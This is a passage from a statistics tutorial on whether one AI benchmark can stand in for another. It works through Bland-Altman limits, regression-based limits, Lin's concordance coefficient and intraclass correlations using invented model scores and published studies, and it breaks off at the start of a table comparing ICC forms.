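An outlier affects both the bias and s. Suppose that a formatting fault had cut Model 10's score on B from 77 to 47. The bias would rise from 6 to 9 and s from 2 to 10.4, which would move the limits to −11.3 and 29.3. One broken run would make the benchmarks look useless as substitutes, even though the other nine models' scores hadn't changed. The analyst should read the model's answers before deciding whether to keep the score. If the score is genuine, it should stay in, because future models may show similar differences. MedCalc offers limits based on the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles, which don't assume a normal distribution, but with ten models these depend almost entirely on the most extreme differences, including the outlier.

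### A perfect correlation with a trend

A trend on the plot suggests proportional bias, a difference that grows or shrinks as scores rise. One pure case is B = 0.8A + 10 exactly, with the same invented A scores.

| Model | Benchmark A | Benchmark B | Average | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 42 | 41 | −2 |
| 2 | 45 | 46 | 45.5 | −1 |
| 3 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 4 | 55 | 54 | 54.5 | 1 |
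| 5 | 60 | 58 | 59 | 2 |
| 6 | 65 | 62 | 63.5 | 3 |
| 7 | 70 | 66 | 68 | 4 |
| 8 | 75 | 70 | 72.5 | 5 |
| 9 | 80 | 74 | 77 | 6 |
| 10 | 85 | 78 | 81.5 | 7 |

The correlation is exactly 1, yet the differences range from −2 to 7. The mean difference, or bias, is 2.5, but it depends on which models the analyst tests. It is 0 for the five weaker models and 5 for the five stronger ones, so an analyst who tested only the weaker models would find no bias and would wrongly expect none in stronger models.

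The standard deviation of the differences is 3.03, so the ordinary limits are −3.4 and 8.4. Calculating the limits this way treats a steady trend as random scatter. If a model scores 40 on A, the limits include a B score 8 points lower, although the formula gives one 2 points higher. If a model scores 95 on A, the formula gives 86 on B, and the difference of 9 is outside the limits.

### Limits that change with the score

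In *Measuring agreement in method comparison studies* (1999), Bland and Altman dealt with trends and uneven spread by letting the limits vary with the average of the two measurements. Here, that is the average of a model's two scores, which we call M. Chatfield and colleagues and MedCalc both describe the procedure.

1. Fit a straight line to the differences: predicted difference = b₀ + b₁M.
2. Take each model's distance from that line, ignoring the sign, and fit a second line to those distances: predicted distance = c₀ + c₁M.
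3. Set the limits at b₀ + b₁M ± 2.46(c₀ + c₁M).

The 2.46 is 1.96 multiplied by √(π/2), which is about 1.25. In a normal distribution, multiplying the average distance from the mean by √(π/2) gives the standard deviation.

With B = 0.8A + 10, every point lies exactly on the first line, −11.1 + 0.22M, so both limits coincide with it. Real scores would scatter. To imitate that, take the amount by which each model's difference in the original ten-model example departs from 6, and subtract it from the B score in the table above. Model 1's difference was 4, which is 2 below the bias, so its B score rises from 42 to 44. The fitted line becomes −11.9 + 0.234M, and the limits are:

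| Average score | Predicted difference | Regression-based limits | Ordinary limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | −1.3 | −5.4 to 2.8 | −5.1 to 10.1 |
| 75 | 5.7 | 1.1 to 10.3 | −5.1 to 10.1 |

The ordinary limits are about 15 points wide at every score, while the regression-based limits are 8 or 9 points wide and rise with the score. The regression-based limits also show where B could replace A. A laboratory with a tolerance of 5 points would come close to accepting B for weak models, but not for strong ones.

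Ten models provide little data for estimating two lines, and the second estimate is especially unreliable. If the plot shows a trend but no change in spread, it is better to skip the second regression and draw the limits at a constant distance above and below the first line, equal to 1.96 times the standard deviation of the points around it.

Bland and Altman wrote in their 1986 paper that ordinary limits, which ignore these complications, tend to be too wide and so should not lead anyone to accept a poor method. That holds for the range as a whole, but ordinary limits can be too narrow in part of it. In the blood samples, the regression-based limits at 2 micromoles per litre are about −0.87 and 0.58, much wider than the ordinary ones. Ordinary limits would not protect a developer who mostly tests models at the end of the scale where the benchmarks disagree most.

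### Average or reference score on the horizontal axis

If A is the established benchmark, it may seem natural to plot the differences against A instead of the average. Bland and Altman (1995), in *Comparing methods of measurement*, argue that this produces a trend even where none exists. A model that gets lucky on A has a high A score and, for the same reason, a large value of A minus B. An unlucky model has a low A score and a small or negative difference. The points therefore slope upwards. If the two sets of scores have equal variances and correlation r, the expected correlation between A minus B and A is

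√[(1 − r)/2]

Against B, the expected correlation has the same size but is negative. Against the average, it is zero.

Their example used 200 blood pressure readings, taken at the finger by a new method and at the arm by the standard one. The difference (finger minus arm) had a correlation of −0.14 with the arm reading and +0.44 with the finger reading. Both were statistically significant, so a researcher could have concluded that the finger method read too low or too high at high pressures, depending on which correlation they used. The difference had a correlation of 0.17 with the average of the two readings.

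*Why Bland-Altman plots should use X, not (Y+X)/2* (Krouwer, 2008) argues for plotting the differences against X, rather than against the mean of the two methods, when X is a reference method. The usual argument for this is that the reference is more accurate than the method under test, so averaging the two moves the horizontal position away from the true value. MedCalc offers both versions.

The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because the false trend comes from random error in the reference. If the reference has almost no error, plotting the differences against it creates no false trend, whereas the average still contains half of the other method's error. *The Bland-Altman method should not be used when one of the two measurement methods has negligible measurement errors* (2022) therefore recommends regressing the differences on the precise measurement. But an established benchmark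 is often the reference only by custom, and its scores are still noisy if it has only a few hundred questions, so the average is the safer default except when comparing a very long benchmark with a very short one.

In the ten-model example, the choice barely matters because r = 0.991 and the false correlation would be about 0.07. Among Models 5 to 7, where r is 0.80, it would be about 0.32. The choice does not affect the ordinary limits, which depend only on the differences.

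### When a slope is an artefact

Using the average does not guarantee that a slope reflects proportional bias. Write s_a² and s_b² for the variances of the two sets of scores and s_M² for the variance of the averages. The slope of A minus B on the plot is then

(s_a² − s_b²) / (2s_M²)

The slope is zero only when the two variances are equal. They may differ because real differences between models produce larger score gaps on one benchmark, which is proportional bias, or because one benchmark has more random error. The formula contains only the total variances, so we can't use the slope alone to distinguish these causes.

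Hopkins (2004), in *Bias in Bland-Altman but not Regression Validity Analyses*, urged researchers to abandon the plot for regression because of this flaw. His main evidence was a simulation in which a manufacturer calibrates a cheap instrument by fitting a regression line that predicts an accurate measurement, the criterion, from the instrument's raw readings. A researcher then tests the calibrated instrument on 400 new people. Regression of the criterion on the calibrated readings correctly gives a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0, but the difference plot still shows a trend.

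Cesana and Antonelli (2023), in *Bland and Altman agreement method*, traced the trend to the calibration step. Regression predictions vary less than the values they predict. With Hopkins's settings, the calibrated readings have a variance of 134, compared with 178 for the criterion, which gives an expected slope of 0.15 for the differences (criterion minus instrument). They argue that the calibration should have used Deming regression, which allows for error in both measurements.

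Whether the calibrated instrument is unbiased depends on which score is held fixed. People with a calibrated reading of 70 also average 70 on the criterion, but people with a criterion value of 70 average only 65 on the calibrated instrument, because calibration shrinks readings towards the population mean of 50. The trend in the plot reflects this real compression of the scores, although the instrument still gives the best prediction of a person's criterion value from their reading. Plotting the differences against the criterion, as Krouwer does, would make the trend steeper, raising the slope from 0.15 to 0.25.

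Hopkins also described a case without calibration, in which two unbiased measurements of the same quantity have random errors of 1 and 2 units and the true values have a standard deviation of 5. The plot shows a trend, but its slope, calculated from the formula, is only 0.06, or about 0.6 units for every ten units of score. Bland and Altman acknowledged this effect in 1995 and added that it would be noticeable only if one method had considerably more error than the other.

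Bland and Altman had their own objection to regression. In their 2003 paper, they simulated two unbiased measurements with equal error and regressed one on the other. The slope was 0.84, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 0.94, and reversing the roles gave 0.89. Random error in the predictor flattens a regression line, so a slope below 1 doesn't prove bias, and neither does a trend on the difference plot. But they recommend regression for predicting one method's result from another's when the units differ. Batterham (2004), who reviewed Hopkins's paper, drew a similar distinction in *Commentary on Bias in Bland-Altman but not Regression Validity Analyses*. He favoured regression for calibration and for comparisons with an accepted standard, but kept limits of agreement for comparing two methods when neither is the standard.

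The plot is harder to defend in a simulation from *Effective plots to assess bias and precision in method comparison studies* (Taffé, 2018). The new method's average reading is 1.2 times the true value minus 4, so it reads 2 units too low when the true value is 10 and 4 units too high when it is 40. The reference method is unbiased but has twice as much random error. The factor of 1.2 raises the variance of the new method's readings, and the extra random error raises the variance of the reference's. The total variances are almost equal, at 121 and 127, so the plot looks flat despite a substantial proportional bias. After Taffé corrects the new method's bias, the variances are no longer close, and the plot shows a trend of about −0.24 even though no bias remains.

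Taffé proposes measuring each person several times with the reference method, estimating the true value from those readings, and comparing the new method with that estimate. In his simulation of 100 people with 10 to 15 reference readings each, this approach estimated the stretch as 1.19, when the true value was 1.2, and the constant as −3.85, when the true value was −4.

For benchmarks, the analyst can estimate how much of a slope comes from unequal noise. Suppose the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, and A has 10,000 questions while B has 100. At 60% correct, the standard error from the finite set of questions is about 0.5 points on A and 4.9 on B. Without any proportional bias, the formula then gives a slope of about −0.05, so A − B is about 2.3 points lower for a model averaging 85 than for one averaging 40. The slope in the B = 0.8A + 10 case is 0.22, which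 is far too steep for such noise to explain and has the opposite sign.

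## Lin's concordance correlation coefficient: one number for closeness to equality

Limits of agreement give two numbers for a pair of benchmarks, which the analyst compares with a tolerance. Someone with a dozen candidate replacements for A may want a single number for each. Lawrence Lin proposed one, the CCC, in *A concordance correlation coefficient to evaluate reproducibility* (1989).

### From squared differences to a coefficient

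The derivation starts with the squared difference between a model's two scores, (a − b)². Squaring stops positive and negative differences from cancelling, and it gives large differences extra weight. NCSS's *Lin's Concordance Correlation Coefficient*, a manual chapter for a statistics program, splits the average squared difference into parts:

mean of (a − b)² = (ā − b̄)² + s_a² + s_b² − 2s_ab

The first term is the squared bias. The other three add up to the variance of the differences, which measures their scatter around the bias.

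If the two sets of scores had the same means and variances but were uncorrelated, the covariance s_ab would be zero and the last term would disappear. Lin divided the actual mean squared difference by this uncorrelated value and subtracted the result from 1:

CCC = 1 − [(ā − b̄)² + s_a² + s_b² − 2s_ab] / [(ā − b̄)² + s_a² + s_b²]

This simplifies to the formula given earlier:

CCC = 2s_ab / [s_a² + s_b² + (ā − b̄)²]

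In the ten-model example, the squared differences add up to 396, so their mean is 39.6. The 6-point bias contributes 36 of this, and scatter contributes only 3.6. The variances are 206.25 for A and 201.85 for B, so uncorrelated scores would have a mean squared difference of 206.25 + 201.85 + 36 = 444.1. The CCC is therefore 1 − 39.6/444.1 = 0.911.

These variances use Lin's original divisor, n. Many programs divide by n − 1, as Nickerson did in a 1997 note on Lin's paper. The choice doesn't affect r, because it changes the numerator and denominator equally. It does affect the CCC, which also contains the squared bias, and that stays the same under either divisor. With n − 1, the CCC in the example is 0.918. The difference between the two values grows as the sample shrinks, so a report of a CCC from only a few models should state the divisor.

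### Precision and accuracy

The CCC is also the product of r and a bias correction factor, C_b. VSNi, the company behind the statistics program Genstat, writes the factor as

C_b = 2 / (v + 1/v + u²)

where v = s_a/s_b is the ratio of the standard deviations and u = (ā − b̄)/√(s_a s_b) is the bias relative to the spread of the scores. epiR's *Concordance correlation coefficient*, the documentation for a function in the R programming language, calls v the scale shift and u the location shift. If the two benchmarks have equal means and equal standard deviations, v is 1, u is 0 and C_b is 1. Any difference in either makes C_b smaller.

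MedCalc's *Concordance correlation coefficient* describes r as a measure of precision and C_b as a measure of accuracy. Precision means how tightly the points cluster around their best-fitting line, and accuracy means how close that line is to the line of equality. The word "accuracy" can mislead because neither benchmark has to be right, and two benchmarks with the same scoring fault can have a C_b of 1.

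In the ten-model example, v is 1.011 and u² is 0.176, so C_b is 0.919. Multiplying C_b by r = 0.991 gives the same CCC as before, 0.911. Nearly all the shortfall from 1 comes from the bias, and a 6-point correction would raise the CCC to 0.991.

The factoring shows how other comparisons from earlier sections reach their values:

| Comparison | r | C_b | CCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-model example | 0.991 | 0.919 | 0.911 |
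| Invented scores with B = 0.8A + 10 | 1 | 0.958 | 0.958 |
| Two peak flow meters, 17 volunteers | 0.943 | 0.999 | 0.943 |
| Farming advice, scientific credibility | 0.94 | 0.30 | 0.28 |

The language-model judges of farming advice had a C_b of only 0.30 because their scores were much higher than the scientists' and had a different spread. By contrast, the peak flow meters had almost the same means and standard deviations, so C_b is nearly 1 and the CCC is almost identical to r. In a comparison like that, replacing r with the CCC adds very little protection against the errors that Bland and Altman warned about.

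The CCC is also not very sensitive to proportional bias. When B = 0.8A + 10, a gap of 10 points on A becomes 8 on B, yet the CCC is higher than in the original example. If the means were equal, shrinking the spread of one benchmark's scores by a fifth would lower C_b only to 0.976. The effect is small because when v is near 1, v and 1/v change by almost the same amount in opposite directions. An analyst who relied on the CCC could easily miss the trend, which is obvious on a difference plot.

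### A confidence interval for the CCC

A CCC from ten models is only an estimate, and it can't go above 1. Its sampling distribution is therefore lopsided when the true value is high, with more room for error below than above. Lin dealt with this by using Fisher's transformation, which stretches the scale near 1:

z = ½ ln[(1 + CCC)/(1 − CCC)]

The transformed value is roughly normally distributed in large samples. In the notation used here, the variance that NCSS gives for z is 1/(n − 2) times the sum of these three terms:

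1. (1 − r²)CCC² / [(1 − CCC²)r²]
2. 2CCC³(1 − CCC)u² / [r(1 − CCC²)²]
3. −CCC⁴u⁴ / [2r²(1 − CCC²)²]

In the ten-model example, the terms are 0.086, 0.826 and −0.376, which add up to 0.537. Dividing by 8 gives a variance of 0.067 and a standard error of 0.259. The CCC of 0.911 becomes z = 1.532, and going 1.96 standard errors either side gives 1.025 to 2.040. To turn these limits back into values of the CCC, the analyst applies the inverse transformation:

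CCC = (e^(2z) − 1) / (e^(2z) + 1)

The 95% interval is 0.772 to 0.967. It extends 0.14 below the estimate but only 0.06 above it.

The second and third terms contribute most of the variance. Both contain u and would be zero without a bias. Because the scores lie very close to a straight line, the uncertainty in this example comes mainly from estimating the size of the bias relative to the spread of the models' scores.

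Old software may give a different interval from the same data. *A note on the concordance correlation coefficient* (Steichen and Cox, 2002) describes the Stata program concord and reports that Lin published an erratum in 2000. The erratum corrected several typographical errors in his 1989 paper that affected the formula for the standard error. Steichen and Cox later disavowed all versions of concord before 2.2.7 because those versions used the uncorrected formula.

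NCSS considers ten observations enough for a legitimate CCC. That is generous, since the interval in the ten-model example runs from 0.772 to 0.967. NCSS's own example has a much narrower interval, 0.986 to 0.998 around a CCC of 0.995 from 15 pairs of measurements, but the two methods there agree almost perfectly. If the ten-model estimates stayed the same, 100 models would narrow the interval to about 0.88 to 0.93. All these intervals assume that the models are unrelated and are random draws from a population with normally distributed scores. Models in real comparisons rarely meet either condition.

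### Similar models lower the coefficient

Suppose the laboratory drops its five weakest models and keeps Models 6 to 10. The bias is still 6 points, and the mean squared difference is almost unchanged, at 41.2 instead of 39.6. But the variances fall to 50 for A and 45.2 for B, because the remaining models are more alike. The CCC becomes

2 × 45 / (50 + 45.2 + 36) = 0.686

The coefficient has dropped from 0.911 to 0.686 (0.726 with the divisor n − 1), although replacing A with B would change these five scores by about as much as before. The five weakest models alone have a CCC of 0.712, and Models 5 to 7, which apart from Model 4 are the closest to the pass mark of 60, have a CCC of 0.36.

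Conversely, widening the range of scores can raise the CCC. If we add two very weak models to the original ten, one scoring 10 on A and 4 on B and the other scoring 15 and 9, the CCC rises to 0.964. The bias doesn't change, because both models have the usual gap of 6 points. A developer could use this to improve a new benchmark's reported agreement without changing any questions.

This happens because Lin divided the squared difference by its expected value for uncorrelated scores, which depends on how much the models vary. The CCC therefore measures the disagreement between benchmarks relative to the differences between models. It shares this weakness with r, even though Lin designed it to measure agreement.

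The CCC can be 0 even when two benchmarks give nearly equal scores, if the models are very similar. Suppose four models score 70, 71, 70 and 71 on one benchmark and 70, 70, 71 and 71 on another. No model's scores differ by more than a point, so the benchmarks would be interchangeable under almost any tolerance, but the covariance is zero and so the CCC is too. Penn State's statistics course page, *Concordance Correlation Coefficient for Measuring Agreement*, explains a value of 0 as no agreement, which would be the wrong reading here.

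High values can be just as misleading. The CCC of 0.943 in the table comes from the peak flow readings of Bland and Altman's 17 volunteers, which the epiR documentation includes. Bland and Altman judged the meters unfit to replace each other, but the volunteers' readings varied so widely, from under 200 to over 650 litres a minute, that gaps of about 80 litres a minute hardly affected the coefficient.

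An analyst needs the means and standard deviations to work back from a CCC to the size of the differences. The mean squared difference is (1 − CCC) times the CCC's denominator, so in the ten-model example it is 0.0892 × 444.1 = 39.6. Its square root is 6.3 points, which the laboratory can compare with its tolerance of 5.

### The exchange of 1997

In a 1997 letter to *Biometrics*, Atkinson and Nevill argued that the CCC, like r and the intraclass correlation, depends on how varied the sample is, so a high value could reflect differences between subjects rather than close agreement between methods. They favoured limits of agreement.

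Lin and Chinchilli replied that agreement has to be judged over the range of measurement in which people will use the methods. On this view, because the coefficient depends on the range, researchers should choose subjects carefully and avoid comparing coefficients from samples with different ranges. There is also a case for measuring disagreement relative to the spread, as the CCC does, because an error of 6 points disrupts a ranking more when the models are 5 points apart than when they are 30 points apart.

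Lin and Chinchilli's defence is sound for choosing among several replacements for A, provided all are run on the same models, but much weaker for deciding whether one replacement is good enough. The laboratory's tolerance of 5 points is based on the harm of releasing a poor model, which is the same whether or not the sample also contains much weaker models. Following the advice about range would also mean sampling models near the pass mark, where the CCC is low.

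Nickerson objected in 1997 that the CCC was hardly new, because it gave almost the same results as an existing intraclass correlation. In one data set, the two differed only in the third decimal place. The algebraic reason involves ICC(2,1), the subject of the next section. Other statisticians had pointed out that Krippendorff published a similar coefficient in 1970. One advantage of Lin's version is that it can be defined using only means, variances and a covariance, whereas an intraclass correlation starts from a particular statistical model of how the scores arise. This difference matters for interpretation, but reporting both coefficients for two benchmarks does not provide two independent pieces of evidence.

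Later reviews repeat the complaint about range and add others. *Quantifying an Agreement Study* collects published criticism of agreement indices, including their sensitivity to the range of the measurements and the make-up of the sample. *Using multiple agreement methods for continuous repeated measures data*, a tutorial for medical researchers, notes that the CCC is not in the original units and that deciding whether it is large enough can be very difficult. Its example, from a study of a chronic lung disease, has a CCC of 0.68 with an interval from 0.60 to 0.72. The tutorial counts it as an advantage that researchers can compute the CCC even when they can't define an acceptable difference, but a laboratory can't test whether two benchmarks are interchangeable until it has defined one.

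### McBride's verbal scale

Many researchers avoid the question of what counts as large enough by using a scale that McBride proposed in 2005. MedCalc reproduces it:

| CCC | Strength of agreement |
|---|---|
| Below 0.90 | Poor |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | Moderate |
| 0.95 to 0.99 | Substantial |
| Above 0.99 | Almost perfect |

McBride presented these cut-offs as a proposal in a report that NIWA, New Zealand's water and atmospheric research institute, prepared for a client. NIWA's *Statistical calculators* describes the institute's online CCC calculator, which the country's Ministry of Health helped fund and which was meant for measurements such as chemical or microbiological concentrations. Two laboratory methods for measuring the same chemical should agree very closely, which may explain why the scale is so strict. The cut-offs are not based on the harm that a wrong benchmark score would do.

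Researchers in other fields borrowed the scale because they had no alternative. *Facial landmark localization by curvature maps and profile analysis*, a study of digital face measurement, applies NIWA's cut-offs to its comparison with manual measurements, citing the lack of any scale in the literature.

For benchmarks, the labels depend heavily on the choice of models. Agreement in the ten-model example is moderate, at 0.911. It is poor among the five best models alone, and adding the two very weak models makes it substantial. If the mean squared difference stayed at 39.6 and the bias at 6, agreement would be "moderate" only if the models' scores had a standard deviation between about 13.4 and 19.4 points. "Almost perfect" agreement would require a standard deviation of 44, which is close to the largest possible on a scale from 0 to 100.

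Sampling error makes the labels even less certain. The interval of 0.772 to 0.967 includes poor, moderate and substantial agreement. NIWA's calculator includes a statistical test to guard against declaring good agreement that arose by chance. One can similarly require the lower confidence limit, instead of the estimate, to reach the chosen cut-off. The one-sided 95% lower limit in the example is 0.80, so the laboratory could not rule out poor agreement even by McBride's criteria.

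### Thirty models at two hospitals

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues published a direct test of whether one evaluation set could replace another. Their cancer-care benchmark has 784 test cases from one hospital in Guangzhou and 157 from another. They ran the same 30 models on both sets and had the same language model mark the answers. For each of five qualities, they calculated every model's mean score on each hospital's cases, then the CCC between the two sets of means, using the divisor n − 1.

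| Quality scored | Lowest to highest model | CCC | Rough 95% interval | Rough typical difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 77.5 to 97.1 | 0.961 | 0.92 to 0.98 | 1.4 points |
| Quality of the decision | 29.8 to 85.6 | 0.948 | 0.89 to 0.97 | 4.5 points |
| Use of key evidence | 51.5 to 89.3 | 0.923 | 0.85 to 0.96 | 3.7 points |
| Judging the patient's current state | 35.1 to 82.5 | 0.839 | 0.69 to 0.92 | 6.7 points |
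| Faithfulness to the record | 73.5 to 95.5 | 0.766 | 0.57 to 0.88 | 3.8 points |

The CCCs and the ranges, which cover both hospitals combined, come from Zhang and colleagues. The last two columns are estimates from those figures. The intervals use Fisher's transformation and assume equal means and variances at the two hospitals. The typical difference is the square root of the mean squared difference. Its estimate assumes that the standard deviation is about a quarter of the range, as it would be for 30 normally distributed scores.

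By CCC, the hospitals agree much better on the quality of decisions than on faithfulness to the record, but their scores probably differ by fewer points on faithfulness. Decision scores span 56 points from worst model to best, so differences of 4 or 5 points hardly lower the coefficient, while faithfulness scores span only 22. Safety also has a high CCC, but its range is the narrowest of the five, so the hospitals' scores for it must be close.

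Individual results fit the estimate for decisions. The same three models came first, second and third at both hospitals, but they scored 2.7, 4.4 and 3.7 points higher at the second. A hospital that only wanted to find the best model could have used either set. With a pass mark of 85, only GPT-5.1 would have passed among these three on the first set, with 85.1. GPT-5.6 Luna would also have passed on the second set, where its score rose from 82.1 to 86.5.

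Zhang and colleagues presented the CCCs as descriptive and gave no confidence intervals for them, although they did calculate intervals for the models' main scores by repeatedly resampling patients. The rough intervals in the table are probably too narrow because they treat all 30 models as unrelated. Of the 30, 23 belong to Alibaba's Qwen family or are medical models built on it, and some are the same model with its reasoning mode switched on or off. Without any intervals, though, a reader might take the gap between 0.839 and 0.766 as real, when even these narrow intervals overlap for most of their length.

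The two sets also had more in common than most pairs of benchmarks. They covered the same disease and used the same marking templates and marker, differing mainly in the patients and the hospital. Even so, two of the five qualities had a CCC below 0.90. The smaller set had only 157 cases, so some of the disagreement may be sampling noise.

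## ICC(2,1): agreement from a two-way analysis of variance

Nickerson objected that an existing intraclass correlation gave almost the same results as the CCC. The closest match is ICC(2,1). It comes from the analysis of variance, which splits the variation in a table of scores into parts with different causes. Shrout and Fleiss described it in *Intraclass Correlations* (1979) for studies in which several judges rate the same people. In a benchmark comparison, the models correspond to the people and the benchmarks to the judges.

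### Splitting a score into parts

The method starts from a model of how each score arises:

score = grand mean + model effect + benchmark effect + residual

The grand mean is the average of every score in the table. A model effect is a model's average score minus the grand mean, and a benchmark effect is a benchmark's average score minus the grand mean. The residual is what is left of a score after subtracting the grand mean and both effects. In the ten-model example, the grand mean is 59.5. Model 1 averages 38, so its effect is −21.5, and benchmark A averages 62.5, so its effect is +3. The grand mean and these two effects add up to 41. Model 1 scored 40 on A, so the residual is −1.

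A residual can have two causes. Model 1 may be slightly worse at A's kind of question than its overall level suggests, or it may have been unlucky. We can't separate these causes with only one score per model on each benchmark, so *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen, 2019) combines them into a single noise term.

Write V_M, V_B and V_E for the variances of the model effects, the benchmark effects and the residuals. Then

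ICC(2,1) = V_M / (V_M + V_B + V_E)

ICC(2,1) is the share of the total variance due to differences between models. It equals 1 only if the benchmarks and the residuals add no variance, so each model gets the same score on every benchmark.

To estimate the variances, the analyst squares the effects and sums them, counting each model effect once per benchmark and each benchmark effect once per model. Dividing each sum by its degrees of freedom, the number of independent values it is based on, gives a mean square.

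| Source | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 4063 | 9 | 451.44 | 2V_M + V_E |
| Benchmarks | 180 | 1 | 180 | 10V_B + V_E |
| Residual | 18 | 9 | 2 | V_E |

In the last column, 2 is the number of benchmarks and 10 is the number of models. Solving for the variances gives V_M = (451.44 − 2)/2 = 224.72, V_B = (180 − 2)/10 = 17.8 and V_E = 2, so ICC(2,1) is 224.72/244.52 = 0.919.

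The usual formula skips the variances and works directly from the mean squares. With n models, k benchmarks, and MS_M, MS_B and MS_E for the mean squares of models, benchmarks and residuals, it is

ICC(2,1) = (MS_M − MS_E) / [MS_M + (k − 1)MS_E + (k/n)(MS_B − MS_E)]

In the example this is 449.44/(451.44 + 2 + 35.6) = 449.44/489.04, which is again 0.919.

### What ICC(3,1) leaves out

ICC(3,1) measures consistency, and its formula drops the benchmark variance from the denominator:

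ICC(3,1) = V_M / (V_M + V_E) = (MS_M − MS_E) / [MS_M + (k − 1)MS_E]

For the ten models, ICC(3,1) is 449.44/453.44 = 0.991, while ICC(2,1) is 0.919. The whole gap comes from the constant difference of 6 points between A and B. Liljequist and colleagues interpret ICC(3,1) as an estimate of the agreement that would remain after correcting the bias. Here the estimate is almost exact, because adding 6 to every B score raises ICC(2,1) to 0.992.

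They also suggest testing for bias with the ratio MS_B/MS_E, which is 180/2 = 90. With two benchmarks, this test is equivalent to the earlier significance test of the bias, so it gives the same p-value and has the same weakness in large samples.

ICC(3,1) is stricter than correlation. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, explain consistency as y = x + c, where one set of scores equals the other plus a constant. Correlation allows any rising straight line. The difference shows up in the invented case with proportional bias:

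| Invented scores | r | ICC(3,1) | ICC(2,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-model example | 0.991 | 0.991 | 0.919 |
| The same, with every B score 30 points lower | 0.991 | 0.991 | 0.257 |
| B = 0.8A + 10 | 1 | 0.976 | 0.962 |

Neither ICC falls far in the last row, so both are as poor as the CCC at revealing proportional bias.

### Almost the same formula as the CCC

With two benchmarks, the mean squares can be rewritten using the variances and covariance from the CCC. Let s² be the variance of the differences, and let all variances use the divisor n − 1. Then

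MS_M − MS_E = 2s_ab

MS_M + MS_E = s_a² + s_b²

(2/n)(MS_B − MS_E) = (ā − b̄)² − s²/n

Putting these into the formula for ICC(2,1) gives

ICC(2,1) = 2s_ab / [s_a² + s_b² + (ā − b̄)² − s²/n]

The CCC has the same numerator and the same denominator, except that it does not subtract the last term, s²/n. In the ten-model example s²/n is 4/10, so ICC(2,1) has a denominator of 489.04 and a value of 0.919, while the CCC has a denominator of 489.44 and a value of 0.918.

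The extra term corrects for sampling error. Because the observed bias is partly chance, its square exceeds the square of the true bias by s²/n on average. ICC(2,1) removes this excess, but the CCC does not. With 100 models instead of ten, the term would shrink to 0.04. Like the CCC, ICC(2,1) rises when the sample contains more varied models.

### Three or more benchmarks at once

ICC(2,1) can measure agreement among any number of benchmarks, k, whereas the basic CCC is limited to two. Suppose the laboratory adds a third invented benchmark, C, whose scores are alternately 1 point above and 1 point below A's: 41, 44, 51, 54 and so on up to 84. The mean squares for the three benchmarks are 675.06 for models, 120 for benchmarks and 1.56 for the residual, and ICC(2,1) is 0.944.

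The overall ICC(2,1) of 0.944 describes how well a score from any one of the three stands in for a score from another, but it doesn't show which ones are close. In pairs, A and C have an ICC(2,1) of 0.998, A and B have 0.919, and B and C have 0.918. A laboratory that saw only the overall figure might miss that C can replace A almost perfectly.

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had six language models mark the same answers on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, then converted all the marks to a range from 0 to 1. If the scale made no difference, every coefficient would be close to 1. For a small Mistral model marking summaries, ICC(2,1) was 0.597 across all three scales. Between pairs of scales, it ranged from 0.543 (0–5 against 0–100) to 0.684 (0–10 against 0–100).

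### Two benchmarks as a random sample

The 2 in ICC(2,1) stands for a two-way random-effects model, which treats both the AI models and the benchmarks as random samples from larger populations. The coefficient therefore describes agreement among benchmarks in general, including ones nobody has run.

That is sensible when, for example, a developer builds dozens of tests by drawing questions from one large bank, tries out three of them, and asks how much it matters which test a model gets. But the laboratory chose A and B specifically and will keep using B in particular. It is hard to say what population the two came from, let alone argue that they were drawn at random.

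The same doubt applies to some published uses. Li and colleagues describe their raters as samples from larger populations. But to compare people with language models, they put the average mark of twelve people in one column and the average mark of six models in the other, and obtained a coefficient of 0.853 on the 0–5 scale. A panel of graduate students and a panel of language models are hardly two draws from one population of raters. The coefficient still usefully summarizes how close those two columns are, but it can't be generalized to a third kind of rater.

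Even if the laboratory accepts the idea of a population of benchmarks, two benchmarks give very little information about how much that population varies, because the estimate of the benchmark variance has only one degree of freedom. In the example, the estimated standard deviation of the benchmark effects is √17.8, or 4.2 points, with a 95% interval from 1.8 to 135 points. The upper limit is impossible, since scores between 0 and 100 cannot have a standard deviation above 50.

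This uncertainty carries over to ICC(2,1), whose standard approximate 95% interval, which programs such as SPSS compute, runs from −0.01 to 0.99 in the ten-model example. Adding models would barely narrow the interval, which would still run from about 0 to 0.98 with a thousand models and the same variances. Adding benchmarks helps more, and including C raises the lower limit to 0.43.

Liljequist and colleagues saw the same behaviour in simulations with 20 subjects and three measurements of each. When the biases had half the standard deviation of the subjects and the noise had a tenth of it, ICC(2,1) averaged 0.81, but the middle 95% of its values ranged from 0.46 to 0.99. ICC(3,1), which excludes the biases, stayed between 0.98 and 1.00.

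### Treating the benchmarks as fixed

The alternative is to treat A and B as fixed, meaning that they are the only benchmarks of interest. McGraw and Wong worked out this case in 1996. They replaced the variance of a population of benchmarks with the variance of the two benchmark effects around their average. The formula for absolute agreement is unchanged, so the coefficient is still 0.919.

Its uncertainty does change, since a repeat would involve new models but the same two benchmarks. The interval given earlier for the CCC, 0.772 to 0.967, is based on this assumption, as is a bootstrap that resamples only the models. Standard software gives −0.01 to 0.99 for the ten-model data, which is the right interval for a question about benchmarks in general. The choice hardly matters for ICC(3,1), because its formula doesn't include the benchmark variance, and the interval is 0.965 to 0.998.

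Liljequist and colleagues illustrate the distinction with two imaginary research groups of three raters each. The raters in the first group have biases of 1, 6 and −1, and those in the second have biases of 10, 6 and −10. Everything else is equal. The absolute-agreement coefficient is about 0.72 for the first group and 0.42 for the second, while consistency is 0.80 for both. If either group repeated its study with the same raters, it would get roughly the same coefficient again, but neither group's absolute-agreement coefficient would be a good guide to a third group.

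### Four decades of advice on choosing a form

The names are confusing because two systems are in use. Shrout and Fleiss set out six forms, numbered by the statistical model and by whether the user will rely on one rating or an average of several. McGraw and Wong extended the list to ten, using A for agreement and C for consistency. For single scores, there are three formulas to choose from:

| 1979 name | 1996 name | Counted as error | Ten-model example |
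|---|---|---|---|
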